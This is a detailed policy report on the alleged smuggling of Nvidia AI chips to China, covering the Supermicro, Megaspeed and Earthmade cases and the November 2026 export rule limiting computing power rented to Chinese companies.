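Nvidia long disputed that its AI chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Fortune. He argued that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and were too large to smuggle easily. That month, Fortune reports, Nvidia also dismissed as "tall tales" the stories in a blog post by the AI developer Anthropic about smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps or packed them with live lobsters.

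The argument about weight applies to racks of 72 chips, but most of the large deals that reporters had uncovered by then involved servers with eight chips, which traders could send as ordinary freight. The evidence of smuggling, though open to challenge, already included these deals, Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers, and interviews with smugglers in several newspapers.

Huang made a similar claim in an interview that Bloomberg published on November 20, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited that interview in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and argued that the criminal cases undermined the claim. Warren and Senator Jim Banks had already challenged Huang's original statement in a March letter to the Commerce Department, also from the committee, noting that he had made it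 while lobbying against export restrictions.

Warren's letter also cited a much larger allegation from Culper Research, an investment firm that was betting against Nvidia's shares. Culper claimed that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in fiscal 2026. That figure includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as illegal diversion, so it is not an estimate of smuggling alone.

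Other denials were narrower. In December 2025, after The Information's report about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom data centers" built to deceive inspectors and had received no tips, according to Gizmodo. By October 2026 it was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of smuggled chips' share of the world's AI computing power, which is only about 3% by Epoch AI's median estimate. But the same chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, which the controls are meant to limit.

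Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are of little use. According to Newsio (2025), it said in July 2025 that building data centers from them was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services and supports only authorized products. It repeated the argument after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, according to Wccftech's *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers*. When Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in a related case, the company added that smuggled chips would get no updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

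Buyers apparently disagree with Huang that smuggled data centres are a dead end. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that a B300 server cost about $1 million on China's gray market, nearly twice the US list price. Few companies would pay that much for a machine they expected to be useless. Buyers can also get repairs without Nvidia. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent shops in China that salvage parts from broken circuit boards of banned chips. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can solve problems in large clusters, where a network or software fault can stop thousands of chips at once.

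Hardware failures alone would probably not ruin a smuggled data center. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, a buyer who made no repairs would lose about 10% of its chips in two years. At the failure rate of one older supercomputer, about 28% a year, the buyer would lose almost half in that time. All of the estimates of smuggled chips include broken and idle ones, so the chips provide less computing power than the totals suggest.

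## March to December 2026: the Super Micro, Megaspeed and Earthmade cases

The two largest allegations behind Epoch AI's estimate concern servers made by Supermicro, formally Super Micro Computer, and chips bought by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a Supermicro cofounder and two other people with diverting servers to China. In December they connected the two allegations by adding a defendant, a Chinese businessman who allegedly bought servers for Megaspeed. A separate case from October involves Earthmade Computer. The alleged sums are $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case and $300 million in the Earthmade case, compared with $160 million in the largest American case of 2025.

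### The March indictment

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a member of Supermicro's board and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

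In most earlier cases, the buyer allegedly lied to the server maker. In this case, two of the accused worked for the server maker, and one of them had helped found it. BIS's lists of warning signs help little when the employees who deal with the customer already know where the servers are going.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In its announcement, the Justice Department didn't say how many of them reached China in total, but it alleged that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures, that is about 16,000 chips in roughly three weeks.

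Those weeks were also the last before exporters were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15. The rule would have required a license for an order of this size from a Southeast Asian company, and BIS dropped the requirement only two days before the deadline. The defendants may have been hurrying to ship before the deadline, though this is only an inference from the dates.

An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", but $2.5 billion would buy 10,000 eight-chip servers at about $250,000 each.

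### Replicas for the inspectors

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

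Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines, in places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. Supermicro's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

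The smugglers who copied serial numbers in 2024 still needed real servers to put them on. Replicas are presumably much cheaper, so smugglers can use them to fake a far larger stock. Replicas would fail if an inspector asked to see the machines running, but a company can say that the servers are still boxed because its data center isn't ready. The Justice Department describes the December display only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so the display may not have fooled the officials.

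The false leases were aimed at a different check, the written confirmation that a data center could run the servers, which BIS had advised sellers to get in its May 2025 guidance. A forged lease can satisfy a seller who only reads documents, but a call to the landlord would probably expose it.

### The alleged buyers

Company-1 has not been officially identified. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes it as a key company in Thailand's national AI effort and lists Alibaba among several end customers. Quartz (2026) identifies it as OBON Corp, of Bangkok, and notes that US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with OBON, Supermicro or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

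If Bloomberg's sources are right, Company-1 was a real business, unlike the shell companies of 2024, and a seller who looked it up would have seen that. A firm building computing capacity for its own country also has a believable reason to order thousands of servers.

### The December indictment

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used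 his companies to hide who the real customers were.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives more detail from the indictment. Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks and so was not a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order would include more than 8,000 chips.

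The messages also suggest what Liaw stood to gain. In April 2025 Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July, as Supermicro began taking orders for new Nvidia servers, Liaw wrote, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" By then Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed. Such messages could help prosecutors prove that the defendants acted willfully, which is often the hardest part of an export case. But it is not clear how many of these servers were shipped.

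Inquisitr reports that one of the customers in China was a conglomerate with ties to the military. This allegation is more serious than most in the 2025 cases, where prosecutors said little about who would use the chips.

| Defendant | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Supermicro cofounder | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Supermicro manager in Taiwan | Fugitive |
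| Sun | Broker | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Shao | Owner of Chinese electronics companies | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Liaw, Chang and Shao each face one count of conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts, which carry up to five years each.

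Sun's guilty plea is the only conviction so far. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports from the court docket that Sun entered it on October 8. The plea covered four counts, one more than the March indictment. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) identifies the additional count as conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sun's admissions don't prevent Liaw from disputing the facts or what Liaw knew.

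Supermicro is not a defendant. In March its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the company had been deceived. It cut ties with the three people, Liaw left the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with an outside law firm. After the December indictment, Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, as The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports. The indictment supports Supermicro on one point, because it describes a compliance team that stopped orders and had to be tricked, but it also describes a board member who could get around that team for more than a year.

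In August, Taiwan also charged nine people accused of illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

### How Megaspeed grew

In 2023, about five months after the United States introduced its chip controls, the Chinese gaming company 7Road sold its subsidiary Megaspeed to a company in the British Virgin Islands, according to Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg reporting. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, owned that company and ran Megaspeed until 2025.

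By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's count from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell series. If half had been B200s and the rest H100s, they would have had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and says Megaspeed's network of owners may have ties to China.

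Those ties matter because, under the headquarters test, every sale to Megaspeed needed a license if its ultimate parent was based in China. On paper the parent was in the British Virgin Islands, but Tom's Hardware reports that the ownership was traced through records to shell companies run from Shanghai. The sales may therefore have been unlawful, whatever happened to the chips later.

### Renting to Alibaba's subsidiary

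Megaspeed rented out computing power, and Chinese customers could lawfully rent it. Before November 2026, the rules restricted the supply of chips to Chinese companies much more clearly than those companies' use of chips abroad that someone else owned.

AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 110 internal approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth US$13.3 billion in total, which the headline gives in Singapore dollars. The total overstates Megaspeed's sales because it includes loans, deposits and amendments to earlier contracts. One of Megaspeed's main customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

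In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, or about $3.45 million per system in both cases, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). In July, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 GB300 modules at about $3.2 million each. Apex's deposits were therefore about as large as the systems' likely purchase price.

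Some of the hardware orders can also be matched to Apex's contracts. A supplementary agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly what 249 racks would provide if each held 72 GB300 chips, which are rated at 2.5 petaflops each at 16 bits. Another agreement with Apex covered 2,248 modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200s.

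The figures suggest that Megaspeed bought particular servers for one Chinese customer, Apex, which paid for them in advance. If Apex had bought the servers itself, the seller would have needed a license, because Apex's parent company is in China. Megaspeed could answer that Apex never owned the servers, would get its deposit back and had no right to move them. But a deposit equal to the full price makes it harder to tell a rental from a purchase on someone else's behalf, which the 2023 rules were meant to prevent.

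The documents don't identify who ultimately used the computing power or show that any hardware reached China. Reuters could not establish which deals were completed or whether anyone had obtained US licenses.

### The investigation and the unproven claims

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short history of the investigation on November 16. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

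Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, about four months before Nvidia did. The order for 249 GB300 modules is dated July, after Nvidia's decision. Speedmatrix placed its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer that the United States blacklisted in 2023. When a chip maker refuses a customer, the customer can still get its chips through a server maker, unless the server maker refuses too. Nvidia now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

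According to Tom's Hardware, inspectors found Nvidia servers at Megaspeed still sealed in their crates. Reporters met only two employees at its Singapore office, and neither knew what the company did. In Malaysia, they found a tiny storefront with no engineers. Sealed crates can have an innocent explanation, since servers may arrive before a building has power. The internal records also describe real data-center projects, including a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts in Malaysia. That is enough for more than 70,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling, so Megaspeed was apparently preparing to run many chips itself.

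Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Their finding doesn't clear Megaspeed under US law. On November 23, 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over the risk that they would divert equipment. Alibaba disputes the blacklisting, a step that requires much less evidence than a conviction.

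The December indictment is the strongest public allegation tying Megaspeed to shipments into China. It concerns servers that Shao and the others allegedly obtained through other companies, so it doesn't show what became of the 136,000 chips in the customs records. Those chips could all be in Southeast Asia even if the indictment is correct, and an inspector could find every chip Megaspeed had imported and still miss the alleged smuggling.

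Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The company says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls, and it has begun an internal inquiry. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Congress has since questioned him about Megaspeed, and in early December he told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Nvidia has delayed a quarterly report while it examines possible export violations. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

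### The Earthmade Computer case

In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of a California man over more than $300 million in servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore. Some of the servers contained gaming chips, which had played little part in the earlier cases.

The most powerful gaming chips are controlled too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has a TPP of about 5,300, and the exemption for gaming chips ends at 4,800. Three RTX 4090s have roughly the TPP of one H100, but each has much less memory and no comparable high-speed link to other chips, so they are more useful for running smaller models than for training large ones.

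Gaming chips are also harder to police because shops sell them to the public one at a time, and a smuggler can buy them from many sellers who have no reason to ask questions. They also make a shipment's dollar value a poor guide to its computing power. An RTX 4090 cost about $1,600 at launch, far less per unit of TPP than an H100. If gaming chips made up a large part of the $300 million, the shipments could have contained more TPP than H100 servers of the same value.

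### A limit per customer and a very large buyer

The table compares the orders that Speedmatrix recorded with Aivres to License Exception LPP's yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s per customer. It assumes eight chips in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 module.

| Order | Value | Chips | H100-equivalents | Yearly allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 | 18,900 | 11 |
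| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 | 18,000 | 11 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 | 8,700 | 5 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 | 6,500 | 4 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 17,900 | 68,000 | 40 |

No buyer could have placed orders like these under LPP. Company-1 could not have made its purchases under LPP either. Epoch AI puts them at 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 83 yearly allowances, which would have required about 42 separate companies over 2024 and 2025. A limit per customer would have changed these cases more than those of 2025, most of which involved about one allowance or less. Both buyers would have had to apply to BIS, and officials would have examined their owners, customers and buildings before the chips shipped.

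It is less certain that BIS would have refused. Company-1 allegedly had false leases ready, and if it was the Thai firm that Bloomberg named, the Thai government might have vouched for it. Megaspeed had signed data-center agreements and had a customer willing to pay billions of dollars in advance. An approved national operator could have installed up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in each country by the end of 2025, so with approvals in Malaysia and Indonesia, Megaspeed could have kept most of the chips it imported.

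Once an operator was approved, the limit would have done little to prevent diversion. An operator with 100,000 H100s that secretly sold 5,000 of them would still be within its ceiling, although it had diverted about three times what LPP allowed an ordinary customer in a year. Officials could discover that chips were missing only by checking the machines, which is in principle easier with one large operator than with dozens of small companies. If 5% of the chips were missing, 45 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, provided inspectors could tell a working server from a replica.

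A large buyer can also order through someone else. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies from Japan and other close allies could have bought any number of chips. An order for 1,000 H100 servers totals about 127 million TPP, half the amount at which the seller would clearly have had to send BIS the buyer's certificate before shipping. The Japanese company that Liaw allegedly wanted to use could therefore have placed the order without a license or advance notice to BIS, and none of the chips would have counted toward a limit on Megaspeed.

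Limits on ownership would also have missed customers who rented. BIS would have counted all of Megaspeed's servers as Megaspeed's, however many of them Alibaba used. Reuters reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other suppliers about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia. Even if each supplier had stayed within its own limit, Alibaba could have used their combined capacity. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 instead counts the computing power a data center supplies to Chinese companies.

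## November 2026: a limit on computing power rented to Chinese companies, and licenses for five more countries

Alibaba's subsidiary Apex rented computing power from Megaspeed instead of buying chips, and the export rules of the time did not clearly forbid this. A BIS rule restricting such arrangements took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know the data center will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. They also need a license for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including License Exception LPP.

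The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS normally drafts export rules itself, but it announced this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

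### Why renting did not count as an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud service is not subject to the export regulations. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud customer never takes possession of the machine. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, provided that foreign users couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

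These opinions are older than the chip controls. By the 2020s, a Chinese company could train a large model on rented chips and download the finished weights. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

Huang is mostly right about a single training run. Over a longer period the difference matters more, because an operator can cut off a customer but nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server. However, a cutoff comes too late if the customer has already downloaded the model.

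### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates rented capacity abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. A December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, found that about 13% of China's remote access to chips came from data centers in the United States, according to Rogelberg. The center attributed most of the American share to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and estimated that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026.

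If 60,000 chips make up most of the 13%, Chinese companies rent at least about 460,000 such chips worldwide. At 60,000 TPP each, those chips would equal about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. But the center's range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the total could be several times smaller or larger.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, before restricting the practice, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to these rentals. SemiAnalysis expects the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029, but that seems unlikely if BIS enforces the new rule strictly.

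### What section 744.24 requires

The new section 744.24 restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent out computing power. BIS did not declare the rental itself an export. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The control covers chips under 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and the computers and boards that contain them.

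The limit covers a customer's "direct or indirect" access, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting through a reseller in Singapore, at least if the exporter knows about the arrangement. BIS also expects exporters and data centers to check who owns and controls their customers. A Chinese parent company that hides its ownership well could evade these checks, as it could the headquarters test.

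US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here. If a Taiwanese company builds Nvidia chips into its own servers, the chips remain covered however little of the server's value is American.

The new control does not cover data centers in the United States, because delivering a chip within the country is not an export. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Johor can still try to rent computing power in the United States. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because the US government can collect more intelligence inside the United States. That may be an argument for letting them rent there, since officials can at least observe it. Some of ByteDance's American rentals may serve TikTok's US business,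 of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, rather than its AI research.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 95 servers with eight H100s each, about 330 B200s, or exactly 200 GB300s. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks would exceed it. BIS may have started from the round number of GB300s, since officials had reportedly used that chip to define tiers in their draft of March 2026.

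This is less than half of LPP's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP, and is small even for training a model of moderate size. At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS used as its threshold for controlling AI models in 2025. They could still adapt an existing model to a particular task or run one for many users.

TPP measures speed, so the limit does not restrict how long a customer may use the chips. Renting 700 H100s uses about 11 million TPP whether the rental lasts a day or a year, although the year-long rental provides 365 times as much computing. Cloud customers also share machines and rent by the hour. If a data center rents the same 500 H100s to one Chinese company in the morning and another in the afternoon, it is unclear whether the operator should count 500 chips or 1,000. Morrison Foerster calls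 the counting method a key issue for companies to raise in their comments.

### Per data center or per customer

The count covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It does not combine a customer's use across unrelated data centers.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia has one site in Johor and another in Kuala Lumpur, and each provides 500 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the chips need a license. The operator could separate the two networks. The Chinese company might then use its own software to divide a training job between the sites over the internet, and whether that would link the data centers again is uncertain.

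Suppose the same Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It has 3,500 in total, or about 55 million TPP, but no data center supplies more than about 11 million. None of the operators needs a license, even if each knows about the other four.

It is less clear whether different Chinese customers at one data center count together toward the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. Wiley's summary uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. The table shows how much difference this makes.

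| Arrangement | Total for Chinese customers | License needed if customers count together | License needed if each counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center, one customer with 800 H100s | 12.6 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
| One data center, two customers with 500 H100s each | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | No |
| Two linked data centers, one customer with 500 H100s at each | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
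| Two linked data centers, a different customer with 500 H100s at each | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | No |
| Five unrelated data centers, one customer with 700 H100s at each | 55 million TPP | No | No |

The word "aggregate" in the threshold supports counting customers together. Counting them separately would let a data center serve fifty Chinese companies with 700 H100s each. It would also let a Chinese company exceed the limit by renting through several subsidiaries, unless BIS counted them as one.

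Large rentals are hard to split among operators. The 249 GB300 racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered, apparently for Apex, total nearly 1.1 billion TPP. A customer would need 90 unrelated data centers to rent that much without any of them exceeding the limit, and the chips would be too scattered to train one large model efficiently. The rule is therefore much better at stopping contracts of that size than at stopping a startup that needs a few thousand chips.

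The limit may also affect operators more than its size suggests. Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying to chips for use in a data center that exceeds the limit, not only to the chips that Chinese customers use. An operator with 50,000 H100s that rents 800 of them to a Chinese company could then need a license for every later delivery to the same site, even of chips for a local bank. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Many may find it simpler to turn those customers away or keep them well below the limit.

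### Later changes of use, and the February deadline

What an exporter knows at the time of sale can be out of date a month later if the operator changes its customers, so BIS also applied the license requirement to such changes. If a Japanese operator buys 10,000 H100s for Japanese customers and then decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator itself needs a license. Legally, the change of use is an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. A company that bought the chips secondhand also needs a license for such a change.

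Data centers that exceeded the limit before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS may be threatening their future supply of chips because of doubt about whether it could punish them for continuing an old contract. The threat should still worry an operator that wants to expand, but one that needs no more chips has less to lose.

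BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. It has not committed to approving or denying them, so operators with ten-year contracts can't easily predict whether they will be able to fulfill them.

### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasoned that the systems used by online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI. Without the exception, Chinese-owned shopping and video apps might have had to move much of their foreign computing or apply for licenses.

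The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the operator may be unable to see. ByteDance, for example, both recommends videos and develops large AI models, and the same H100s can do either job. An operator could ask for a signed statement or look for patterns in network traffic, since a large training run keeps many chips exchanging data for weeks. But developers also train recommenders on large clusters, so these patterns may not distinguish the two uses. A Chinese company with a real recommender business could use it as cover for other work.

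### Licenses for five more countries

Under the second main change, exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, no matter who rents the chips. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also restored the older license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which had been missing from the written regulations since January 2025.

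Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in the criminal cases, and Megaspeed imported chips into Indonesia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from the public cases. BIS may have unpublished information, or it may want to act before smugglers move there.

Sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Each example below involves an order for 1,000 H100s. The chips are for non-Chinese users unless the table mentions a Chinese customer.

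| Buyer | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University in Kuala Lumpur | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur | No | Exclusion for US-based companies, with a report |
| Japanese cloud company in Kuala Lumpur | Yes | The exclusion covers only US-based companies |
| Polish company in Warsaw | No | Poland is not on a restricted list |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Warsaw | Yes | Headquarters test |
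| Polish operator that will rent all 1,000 to a Chinese company | Yes | Section 744.24 |

American cloud companies thus gain an advantage over local and Japanese competitors in Southeast Asia. Section 744.24 still applies to them, so an American company in Kuala Lumpur needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba.

The exclusion is weak against front companies based in the United States, as the alleged ones in the American cases of 2025 were. Such a company could open a branch in Malaysia and meet the headquarters condition without lying about its ownership. The reports should help, because they would give BIS a record of chips that previously reached Malaysia without any license or notice. But they will be useful only if someone compares them with what is actually in the data centers.

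In 2023, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most buyers in country groups D:1 and D:4. A similar presumption would be hard to justify for countries that BIS has just singled out over chip diversion, but frequent refusals would damage a large data-center industry. The requirement's effect will therefore depend heavily on how officials handle the first applications.

Smugglers can also switch to other countries. Konstantin Pilz, the founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that their networks would probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. India is not among the five either, although C4ADS traced small shipments of restricted chips through it. BIS can respond faster than before, because the Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions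 and tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. It is still restricting one region after another, an approach Carnegie criticized in 2025, but with a shorter delay between steps.

### No exemption for small orders

License Exception LPP, which allowed each customer about 1,700 H100s a year, existed only as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS has now repealed that exception along with the country allocations. The main license exception that remains from the rule is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers shipments for making chips and doesn't help companies that want to use them.

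No comparable exemption by quantity has replaced LPP. A hospital in Jakarta needs a license to buy a single H100 server, while a company in Warsaw can buy 10,000 without a license. The 12 million TPP threshold doesn't help the hospital because it applies only to the separate control on remote access. The old exception for low-value shipments doesn't help either, since its limit of a few thousand dollars per order is less than the price of one H100. BIS also has exceptions for some weaker chips and gaming chips, but these depend on the type of chip rather than the quantity.

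This makes the rule stricter than LPP against small front companies. The electric appliance company's Malaysian shell could not have bought even one server without an official seeing its name. But BIS must also process applications from universities and small businesses that pose little risk, and a hurried official may examine a front company's application no more carefully than one of theirs. An exemption for two or three servers a year would have spared many honest buyers from applying, but it would also have helped a smuggler who was willing to register a few dozen companies.

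### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. These claims matter because BIS generally has five years to seek civil penalties, and Chinese companies have rented chips worth billions of dollars since 2023.

The argument for illegality rests mainly on the headquarters test. In guidance of May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) applied the test to chips that are "for" companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule never suspended this test. If an operator orders particular servers for a Chinese customer that has paid the full price in advance, an official could argue that the chips were for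 that customer, regardless of who legally owned them.

The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 are evidence against the view that all large rentals to Chinese companies already needed a license, and so is BIS's guidance of May 2025. In that guidance, BIS warned cloud providers only about models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, which would have been oddly narrow if all large rentals already needed a license. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS also assured "bona fide" data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop their existing activities. And BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing ones covered less.

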